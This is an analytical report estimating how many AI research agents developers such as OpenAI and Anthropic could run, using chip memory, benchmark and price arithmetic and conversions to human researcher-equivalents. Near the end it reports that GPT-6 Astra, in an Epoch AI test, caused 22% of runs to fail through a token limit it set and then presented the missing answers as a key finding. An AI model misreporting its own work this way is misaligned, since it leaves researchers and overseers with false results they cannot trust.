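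Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of the cost of diverting chips. Suppose serving customers took 60% of its compute in the third quarter. Moving a tenth of its total compute to research agents would then remove a sixth of its serving capacity, and if revenue fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $2.8 billion a quarter. Renting the same number of chips, around 200,000 to 300,000 H100e, at the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX would cost $2 billion to $3 billion a quarter. Because the two costs are similar, a developer would probably rent extra chips rather than turn customers away, if it could find chips to rent.

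The loss could be smaller than that, because Anthropic would presumably cut its least profitable work first, such as discounted batch jobs. It could also be larger and last longer, because customers who could not get enough capacity for a month might not return. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and switch between them, and Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

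Giving agents the whole stock of chips would cost Anthropic nearly all its revenue, about $17 billion a quarter, while it kept paying for the chips. It could survive this for a while, since at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due over the next twelve months. Using the whole stock in an upper bound is therefore not absurd, but a developer would have to expect extraordinary results from its agents before giving up its business for them. So far Anthropic has kept serving its customers and rented more chips, including through a deal with SpaceX worth up to $15 billion a year.

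## How many agents one chip can run

If OpenAI kept half of its research pool for experiments, it could give agents about 1.2 million H100e within weeks. How many agents those chips could run depends on the model, how fast each agent works and how much text it has to keep in context. For Nvidia's GB300, an improved version of the GB200, estimates range from 1 agent per chip to more than 50.

Outsiders can estimate how many agents one chip can run from the arithmetic each token needs, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, or the price of a chip-hour compared with that of an agent-hour. Memory speed gives the most realistic estimates for agents, and benchmarks now measure its effect directly. Counting the arithmetic quickly gives an upper limit. Comparing prices is useful when an outsider knows what a developer spends but little about how it runs its models.

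### Counting operations

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by its parameters, which are the numbers it learnt in training, and adds up the results. Each parameter that takes part needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. In many large models only a small part of the parameters is active for any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, has roughly 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The calculation then takes two steps:

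> tokens per second per chip = peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

> agents per chip = tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Generating one token with DeepSeek V4 Pro takes 98 billion operations. At its peak, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would generate about 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI fitted a theoretical model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed. At that rate, an H100 would generate about 13,000 tokens a second, enough for about 440 agents that each write 30 tokens a second.

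The estimate of 440 agents is far too high, partly because an agent reads much more than it writes. Epoch AI models a medium-length agent request as 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A chip that processed all of that input from scratch would handle 26 tokens for each one it wrote, which would cut the estimate to 17 agents. In practice, chips can reuse processing from earlier requests for most of the input, and with 95% reuse the estimate would be about 190.

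The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the compute needed to process a whole input grows with the square of its length. But even with attention included, the amount of arithmetic does not explain why an H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100, sustained only 1.4 agents in a realistic test with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

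Counting operations still gives an upper limit that better engineering can't exceed for a given model, and it needs little information. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, also started from operations per day. But outsiders don't know the number of active parameters in the models that OpenAI and Anthropic use internally. If a model had 500 billion active parameters, each of the figures above would be about ten times lower.

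### Why memory sets the limit

A model processes all the input tokens in parallel in prefill, then writes the output one token at a time in decoding. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can compute with them. In prefill, one fetch serves thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In decoding, one fetch produces only one token for each session.

In Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, reading the parameters from memory takes far longer than doing the arithmetic. The model has 1 trillion parameters, which occupy 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A GB200 rack links 72 chips that can together read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. If the rack served a single session, it could write at most about 1,150 tokens a second,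 and its arithmetic units would be idle almost all of the time.

Operators avoid this waste by serving many sessions together, so that one fetch of the parameters produces a token for each session. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI calculates that a rack's total output keeps rising until it serves about 870 sessions. At that point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding sessions slows each one without raising total output.

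Sessions can't share the data that belongs to each one. To relate a new token to the earlier text, the model needs a set of numbers for every earlier token, known as keys and values. The chip stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For Kimi K2.6 the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token of text, or 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and about 3 gigabytes for 88,000. The chip has to read a session's whole cache every time it writes a token for that session, so it reads more data per token in a long session, even when nothing new has happened in it.

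Agents depend on the KV cache more than chatbots do. Each time an agent calls a tool, such as a program that runs its code, the result comes back in a new request that contains the entire session so far. An agent that makes 200 such requests averaging 27,000 tokens reads 5.4 million tokens, nearly all of which it has read before. If the chip still holds the cache, it needs to process only the new tokens. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from real coding sessions, more than 95% of the input was already in the cache, which cuts the work of prefill at least 20-fold.

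The cache has to be stored while the agent waits for its tool, so memory size is a limit as well as memory speed. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, or about 288 gigabytes per chip, and one copy of Kimi K2.6 spread across the rack takes only 7 gigabytes per chip. The rest of a chip's memory could hold about 90 sessions of 88,000 tokens, the median input length in SemiAnalysis's replayed sessions. A tenth of the inputs were longer than 272,000 tokens, and a chip could hold only about 30 sessions of that length.

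Research agents may strain memory more than coding agents. While an agent waits hours for an experiment, its cache still takes up space. The operator can move the cache to slower storage, or delete it and run a full prefill when the agent resumes.

Operators also get more from the same memory through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which saves fetches. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a fixed number of sessions but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. In the 111 test runs, however, chips used only about 30% of their peak memory speed, a figure that also accounts for the time they spend passing data to one another. After these corrections, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second on the short requests.

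The table shows estimates of how many sessions one chip can run. Each estimate is Epoch AI's total tokens per second for the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, divided by the number of chips and then by 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumed for each user.

| Input per request | Output of all chips (tokens per second) | Output per chip (tokens per second) | Sessions per chip |
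|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

With the same model and chips, the number of agents falls about 40-fold as the input grows 16-fold. Epoch AI's calculation assumes the chips process each input from scratch, so the last row understates the number for agents whose sessions stay in the cache. Even so, any figure for agents per chip means little without the session length.

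### Measuring agents directly

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has built a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that directly measures how many agents hardware can run at once. The company recorded three open models fixing problems in public code repositories, and the benchmark replays these sessions on the hardware under test. According to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. After each tool call, the simulated agent pauses for as long as such a tool usually takes, from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second.

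The test then finds the largest number of agents that the hardware can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the software doubles the number of agents until the system misses its target, then narrows in on the highest number that passes. To pass, the system has to write at least a set number of tokens per second on three quarters of the requests and start answering 95% of all requests within a set time. Operators may use the cache, speculative decoding and the other techniques they use in production, which many older benchmarks switch off.

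The first round, in June 2026, used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, at a minimum speed of 30 tokens a second with the first token within 10 seconds. That minimum is very probably right for the 57.5, although Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second as its tiers for this model and Nvidia uses 20 and 60 in another post. Forkast, a trade publication, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens a second, and Nvidia reports 61,400 at 30. These figures are consistent, since both work out to about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt. At 20 tokens a second, a GB300 would run about 86 agents.

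Because the count depends on the minimum speed, it is effectively a measure of throughput. Artificial Analysis has since made total throughput its main result and plots it against the speed of each request, so users can choose the minimum themselves.

The per-megawatt figures are easy to misuse with power-based estimates of compute stocks because Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the processor and its memory draw. For a GB300, that is about 940 watts, based on Nvidia's numbers. Even the older GB200 needs about 2,090 watts once the rest of the equipment is counted, so a data centre with a megawatt of IT power would run fewer than 30,000 of these agents, less than half the headline number.

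The estimate of 57.5 agents may also be too high for research. SemiAnalysis' replayed sessions had a median input of 88,000 tokens, more than three times AgentPerf's mean. AgentPerf's longest pause for a tool is also only 5 seconds. An agent that reads a large body of code and waits for training runs would need more memory than the agents in the benchmark.

### Why H100e misleads between generations

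A GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200 in AgentPerf. An H200 has 76% more memory than an H100 but counts as only one H100e, because it is no faster at arithmetic. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. The GB300 has the same memory speed as the GB200 and is 1.5 times as fast on 4-bit numbers, but H100e depends on 8-bit speed. If both chips have the same 8-bit speed, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and H100e understates its advantage over the H200 in running agents by a factor of about 16. If the GB300's 8-bit speed is also 1.5 times the GB200's, it counts as 3.8 H100e and the factor is about 11.

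Much of the gap comes from fitting a very large model into memory. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes, so the model fills 70% of it and leaves little room for the agents' caches. In a GB300 rack, the model fills about 4%. The rack also spreads the model over 72 chips joined by very fast links, which Nvidia credits with much of the gain. AgentPerf's numbers work out to about 11 agents on the eight-chip server and about 4,100 on the rack.

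Some of the gap comes from tuning rather than hardware. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup for the benchmark, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and warns that it may have more room to improve. Artificial Analysis has also seen setups for this model improve almost daily since DeepSeek released it. A smaller model would also narrow the gap, since it would fit easily on the older server. The 16-fold figure is probably close to the worst case.

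*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes a better unit, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Li's finding that capacity for running agents has grown much faster than 8-bit computing power is based on this index. Memory speed has grown faster than arithmetic speed across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

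Li's figures mean that agents per H100e rose about 1.8-fold in a year. This is compatible with a 16-fold gap between generations because old chips stay in use for years. Suppose a new chip runs 16 times as many agents per H100e as an old one, and new chips' share of all H100e rises from 30% to 60%. The average then rises from 5.5 to 10 times the old chip's figure, a 1.8-fold increase.

The age of a developer's fleet can therefore matter more than its size. If the AgentPerf ratio holds, a developer with half its H100e in H100s and H200s would run only slightly more than half as many agents as one with the same total all in GB300s. The comparison is harder for Anthropic and Google DeepMind because AgentPerf's first round covered only Nvidia and AMD systems, not the Amazon and Google chips these companies rely on.

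### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

The most ambitious estimate based on agents per chip so far covers the whole industry. Li and Bye converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips. They used this fast memory because AI chips need it and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They counted hardware that manufacturers could produce, and warn that delays in building data centres could postpone its use.

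Running the most capable models, these chips could supply as many working hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by the hours factor of 4.2 gives about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Epoch AI describes the 8 billion figure as an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

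If Li and Bye's number of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per chip is close to AgentPerf's 57.5 per GB300, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Running their 33 million to 170 million frontier agents on the same chips would mean 1 to 5 agents per GB300, or 0.4 to 2 per H100e. Each frontier agent would then take up 12 to 58 times as much capacity as a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent.

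That ratio is large, and prices suggest a smaller one. Apple reportedly limits some engineers to $300 of tokens a day, which Epoch AI calculated would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If prices tracked chip use, an Opus agent would need only 5 times the capacity of a Kimi agent. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both very large open models. If they also need roughly similar capacity, a GB300 could run about 11 Opus agents, or nearly 5 per H100e.

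Opus 4.7 was not the largest model even when Epoch AI made this comparison, and newer frontier models may need more capacity. Long research sessions would also reduce the number of agents each chip can run. For a fleet of mostly Blackwell chips, about 1 frontier agent per H100e seems a reasonable best estimate, which is near the middle of Li and Bye's range on a logarithmic scale. The upper bound should be about 5. For a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, the corresponding figure is about 23 at 30 tokens a second.

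Li and Bye are unsure that anyone will want so many agents. They calculate that if only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, the chips could support far more agents than customers pay for. A developer with idle chips could use some of them for research, so a glut would raise the number of research agents.

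### Working from price

An outsider who knows what a developer spends can avoid the engineering altogether:

> running agents = spending on agents per hour ÷ cost of one agent-hour

> agents per chip = cost of one chip-hour ÷ cost of one agent-hour

The cost of an agent-hour has to be estimated from actual bills. The software developer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 sessions of OpenAI's Codex over 30 days, which used 603 billion tokens and cost $1.3 million. If all the sessions ran without a break, they totaled 72,000 hours, and each agent-hour cost about $18. Anthropic reported a similar figure, about $22 an hour, for its automated alignment researchers, agents that it set to work on AI safety research.

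Steinberger's sessions are a large-scale example of the rereading problem. Each session used about 8.4 million tokens an hour, or 2,300 a second. At 30 tokens a second, a session writes only 108,000 an hour, so about 99% of the tokens must have been input, most of it presumably from the cache. The average price was about $2.16 per million tokens.

The $18 figure is low because it assumes the sessions never stopped, and spreading the same bill over fewer active hours would raise the cost of each hour. On the other hand, a session that hands work to several others counts as several running agents, so if Steinberger's sessions did this, each agent cost less. For comparison, Epoch AI's Apple calculation implies about $60 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7, including the cost of the input. At that rate, an agent writing 30 tokens a second would cost about $6.50 an hour. On Kimi K2.6 it would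 cost about $1.30.

At $18 an hour per agent, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on agents could keep about 6,300 running around the clock. At that rate, if an H100e costs $2 an hour to rent, it could support only 0.11 agents, about a ninth of the best estimate from memory and benchmarks.

The difference arises mainly because Steinberger's $18 is what OpenAI charges, which is well above what it spends on chips. The list price also covers staff, research, free users and chips that sit idle outside peak hours. Anthropic probably spends 30 to 40 cents on serving compute per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar, the $18 corresponds to between $5 and $7 of compute. Even this includes idle capacity, which a developer's own agents could use at almost no extra cost.

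Li and Bye's revenue figures suggest a bigger markup than the factor of about 3 implied by the accounts. A fifth of 33 million GB300-equivalents is about 6.6 million chips, so revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year would be roughly $45 to $90 per chip-hour. A GB300 costs about $5 an hour at $2 per H100e-hour, or about $11 at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. List prices would then be 4 to 18 times the cost of the chips. This calculation assumes full load and full price, so much of the difference probably comes from large customers' discounts and from chips that earn nothing for part of the day.

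If a GB300 costs $5 an hour and runs 1 to 5 frontier agents, each agent costs $1 to $5 an hour in chips. The $1 billion budget would then run about 23,000 to 114,000 agents. An upper bound should use chip costs rather than list prices, because a bound based on list prices could fall below the number of agents a developer is running. Unreleased models also have no list price, and they may be larger than anything on sale. A developer is most likely to use these models for its own research.

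### The same stock runs more agents each year

These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. If the price of an agent-hour fell as fast, a fixed budget would buy about 13 times as many agents of the same ability after a year.

Part of this comes from better hardware, which doesn't increase the number of agents a developer's existing chips can run. Li's figures allow a rough correction for this. If newer chips raised the number of agents per H100e about 1.8-fold in a year, and the rental price of an H100e stayed the same, better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.8 out of the 13. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from better software, smaller models that match last year's larger ones, and lower profit margins. Chips that could run 10,000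 agents of a certain ability could run up to about 70,000 a year later.

The factor of 7 is uncertain in both directions. Some of the fall in price, including part of Anthropic's recent cuts, probably comes from lower profit margins, which don't affect how many agents a chip can run. But chip rents rose in early 2026, so software must have improved by more than the calculation allows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also uses falling prices as a proxy for efficiency. It combines scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and software engineering with old price lists from the Internet Archive, and fits an exponential decline in the price of each level of performance.

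A developer usually wants agents better than last year's, though. When it moves its research agents to a new and larger model, it gives up some of the gain in numbers for better agents, so the number of frontier agents per chip may hardly rise. The figure of 1 frontier agent per H100e could therefore stay roughly right for some time, even as the number of agents as good as today's best that the same chips could run keeps multiplying.

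## How many human researchers a running agent stands for

A developer can run about one frontier agent per H100e, each writing perhaps 30 tokens a second. The number of human researchers those agents stand for depends on how many hours they work and how much they produce per hour. The hours are fairly easy to calculate, but the main ways of estimating output per hour differ several hundredfold.

### Hours and speed

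The hours factor of 4.2 changes somewhat with the assumed working week. *Compute as People*, a rough estimate of how much human labour the world's AI chips could supply, relies on a salary calculation that assumes a 2,000-hour working year, which would make the factor 4.4. A 60-hour week would lower it to 2.8. Li and Bye use only this conversion to reach their figure of hundreds of millions of full-time employees, and they point out that it doesn't account for how much faster than people agents can work or for how the quality of their work varies.

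The number of agents could be corrected for their speed, but a developer partly chooses that speed. At 0.75 words per token, an agent that writes 30 tokens a second produces 1,350 words a minute, about 3.6 times Epoch AI's estimate of around 380 words a minute for human thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, so an hour of the faster agent costs five times as much. If price is proportional to chip use, the same chips could run only a fifth as many of the faster agents, which together would write half as many tokens.

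Neither an agent's working hours nor its writing speed measures its output. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Both models can work 168 hours a week, yet Astra's score per hour was about twice Sol's. Faster writing also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting on its tools. If half of a job is waiting for tests to run, an agent that writes 2.5 times as fast finishes in only 30% less time.

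### Equating tokens with human work

Estimators have tried to get at output more directly by asking how many tokens are worth an hour of a person's work.

The simplest estimate uses human thinking speed. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Epoch AI starts from thinking because people think far more words than they speak or write. The weak point is the assumption that a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought. For some tasks it is worth more. GPT-5, for example, translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking.

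A second approach compares the tokens a model uses with the time a person takes on the same task. METR, which evaluates AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour working day is equivalent to 0.8 million to 8 million tokens. That is 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed. This approach gives better evidence because it compares finished work, but it covers only software tasks that the model finished.

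The oldest approach compares computing power rather than token output. It divides the developer's operations per second by a guess at the human brain's, commonly 10<sup>15</sup>. Nobody knows the brain's figure with any precision. Another oddity is that better software never adds workers to the estimate. If engineers halve the operations a model needs per token, the same chips produce twice as many tokens, but the number of brains stays the same.

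The table applies each approach to one agent that writes 30 tokens a second around the clock. The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5.

| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per human hour | Human hours per agent-hour | Researcher-equivalents per running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 3.6 | 15 |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 100,000 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
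| METR tasks, most tokens | 1 million | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Operations of the brain | 6–36 million | 0.003–0.018 | 0.01–0.08 |

A single running agent could therefore stand for anywhere from about a hundredth of a researcher to 15 researchers. The METR rows deserve the most weight, but even they differ by a factor of 10.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI used these conversions in its October 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. From press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At full speed those chips would perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> 8-bit operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they reached 5% to 30% of that in practice, which gave about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. It based this assumption partly on its findings for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1.

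GPT-5's size is not public. Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter, that gives the 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the day's operations by that range gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

It then estimated the same number from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and that growth suggested about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for businesses that call the model from their own software, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day that summer, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

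Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 in a human thinking day gives about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the 0.8 million to 8 million tokens in a day of METR tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and reported a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The logarithmic midpoint of the METR range is 7.6 million, so the thinking-speed estimate seems to have raised the top of the interval without raising the median.

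The 7 million already allows for chips that run day and night, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count the nights twice.

Epoch AI says the brain method gives about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer than its own result, but its figures don't support that ratio. A brain at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day, and 10<sup>25</sup> divided by that is 116,000. The median of 7 million is 60 times larger, or 70 times if the 116,000 is rounded down to 100,000. A ratio of 500 would require a median of 50 million or more, which is nearer the thinking-speed figure. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the brain method because it assumes the brain works 24 hours a day. With an 8-hour day, the same chips would equal about 350,000 workers, and the median would be 20 times larger.

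A more serious problem is that the estimate seems to imply too many agents per chip. Nineteen trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100e is about 460 tokens a second per H100e, enough for 15 agents at 30 tokens a second, but the best estimate for today's frontier models in long agent sessions is about one agent per H100e. The gap could arise because chat messages are short and GPT-5 was probably smaller than the models a developer would now use for research. Epoch AI also notes that long inputs would lower the utilisation it assumed. With one agent per H100e, the same 480,000 chips and the same METR conversion give roughly half a million workers, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

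### A check from prices

*Compute as People* converts compute to human labour using cost instead of operations. It starts from METR's study, in which models did about 13 hours of expert work for $80 at list prices, or roughly $6 per human hour. An H100 from Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour, so *Compute as People* concludes that half an hour of one H100 equals an hour of expert labour on the tasks that models could already do.

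The calculation implies that an H100 costs about $12 an hour, while large developers pay closer to $2. But the $6 is a list price, and the computing itself probably costs about a third as much. With both corrections, an hour of human work takes about one H100-hour. At one frontier agent per H100e, an hour of agent work would then equal about an hour of human work, near the favourable end of the METR range. The underlying data come from older and probably smaller models, which suggests that the true figure for a frontier agent is lower.

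The same post then estimates that the world's roughly 4 million H100e at the end of 2024 could supply 8 million human work-hours every hour, and compares this with a billion knowledge workers to get about 1%. This doesn't account for chips running around the clock while people work only part of the week. With that adjustment, 8 million work-hours an hour equal about 34 million full-time workers, or a little over 3% of knowledge workers.

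It also cites token counts from RE-Bench, a METR test in which agents and human experts attempt the same machine-learning research problems. An average 8-hour agent run read about 29 million tokens, wrote about 499,000 and cost $123, compared with the $1,855 METR paid a human expert. The agent wrote about twice as many tokens as a person thinks in a working day. These counts cover whole runs regardless of the quality of the results, so they measure how many tokens an agent uses in a working day but not the value of its work.

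### What the conversions leave out

All of these equivalences measure efficiency and not capability, so they hold only for tasks the agent can do.

The favourable cost comparison in *Compute as People* comes from successful runs, but failed attempts also use tokens, even on feasible tasks. If an agent needs 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, it uses 600,000 tokens on average per finished task, provided that an automatic test can tell success from failure. A lot of research has no such test, so someone has to read each attempt. If each reading takes ten minutes, that person spends an average of 20 minutes per finished task. For a task that would have taken them an hour, this reading cancels a third of the time the agent would have saved.

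At lower success rates, the agent no longer saves human time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the index began. If an agent succeeded on 15.8% of attempts at an hour-long task, a person would spend about 63 minutes reading more than six attempts for each success. Retrying may not even work, because an agent that fails a project for lack of some skill, rather than by bad luck, will probably fail it again.

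The conversions also leave out the work of steering agents. When a researcher sets an agent's goal, answers its questions and corrects its course, a conversion based on token counts treats that labour as the agent's. OpenAI's own figures give a partial measure of how much steering its agents need, which directly affects how many of them one person can supervise.

Counting in researcher-equivalents also assumes that research output adds up, so that a thousand average researchers equal a hundred who are each ten times as productive. But much progress comes from a few people who choose the right problem, and a thousand average researchers may not replace one of them. Copies of a single model are at a disadvantage to a thousand different people, because they share the same training and will tend to propose the same experiments and miss the same mistakes. A developer can try to make up for this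 by running many copies and keeping the best result, but doing so requires someone who can tell which result is best.

### Agents on real work

Epoch AI has tested how far agents are from doing a researcher's job, using its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the attempt to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

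Staff graded the output on the criteria they would use to judge a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised all of that work. They also doubt that 65% of the points means 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have earned the easier points.

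In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment and set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An unsupervised agent that did this in a developer's research programme would use compute and leave a false result for others to build on, so its researcher-equivalent for that day would be negative.

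*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor basis for estimating the output of an agent-hour. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which weakens the case for running many copies and letting a model choose the best result.

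The test is somewhat harsher than real use. A developer's staff would give an agent several tries and some guidance, and much of AI research is coding and data analysis, where Epoch AI found the leading models strongest. The tasks also exclude work that models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much of a researcher's day an agent could take over, but they do show that an agent should not yet be counted as a whole researcher.

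A test on AI research itself supports the same conclusion. R&D World describes a study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, credits for renting chips and open access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appears to cover the same study and reports that two runs each spent less than half of the budget, even though the instructions encouraged the agents to use it. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats to the findings and continued.

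By the hours factor, an agent that runs for six days works 144 hours, or 3.6 working weeks for a full-time researcher. Few researchers would spend three of those weeks refining an approach they had already found inadequate. The two runs are a tiny sample, and both models are older than Fable 5.2, so the result may not hold for long.

### Errors in opposite directions

Counting each running agent as one full researcher, or as 4.2, overstates the labour agents supply now. Agents can't do some of the work, they fail at some of what they attempt, and people still have to direct and check the rest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still finds that it does important parts of many tasks much worse than people. A job usually includes some of those parts, and a person has to do them.

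The same count may later understate the agents' labour. Once agents can do a whole research task, their speed lets them finish it sooner than extra people could, and they may have skills that no number of human hours can match. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That work can't sensibly be converted into a number of average physicists, because hiring more of them might never have produced the solutions. Epoch AI also points out that millions of agents could share what each one learns on the job, which human workers do slowly and badly. It regards its method as at best a lower bound on AI's economic effect once AI can do most tasks.

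Cost is another reason to count an hour of an agent's work as less than an hour of a human researcher's. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. At those prices, a developer can afford experiments and checks that it would never have paid a person to carry out. These are useful, but worth less per hour than the work it would have paid a person to do.

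For late 2026, the METR range of 0.11 to 1.1 human hours per agent-hour is the best starting point. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.34. Halving that to account for failed attempts and human checking gives roughly 0.2, or about 0.8 researcher-equivalents per running agent, on tasks that agents can do. The halving is a judgement, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. GPT-5's token counts are more than a year old, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task or use more to do it better.

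An upper bound should use the thinking-speed figure of 3.6, which makes each running agent worth 15 researchers. This assumes that every token a frontier model writes is worth a token of a researcher's thought, and that agents never fail or need supervision. Current agents fall far short of that ratio on open-ended research, though they may already exceed it on well-defined coding tasks with reliable tests.

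## A worked upper bound, set beside published estimates

This worked example uses OpenAI at the end of 2025 because the company has disclosed its power capacity and press reports describe how it divided its compute. Both columns of the table start from Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million H100e. They differ only in the number of frontier agents per GB300, which is between 1 and 5 based on Li and Bye's figures.

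| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 1.74 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| GB300-equivalents, at 2.53 H100e each | 0.69 million | 0.69 million |
| Frontier agents per GB300 | 1 | 5 |
| Running agents, if every chip runs agents | 0.69 million | 3.4 million |
| Running agents, on the research half | 0.34 million | 1.7 million |
| Running agents, on a fifth of the research half | 69,000 | 340,000 |
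| Working-hours equivalent of that fifth | 0.29 million | 1.4 million |

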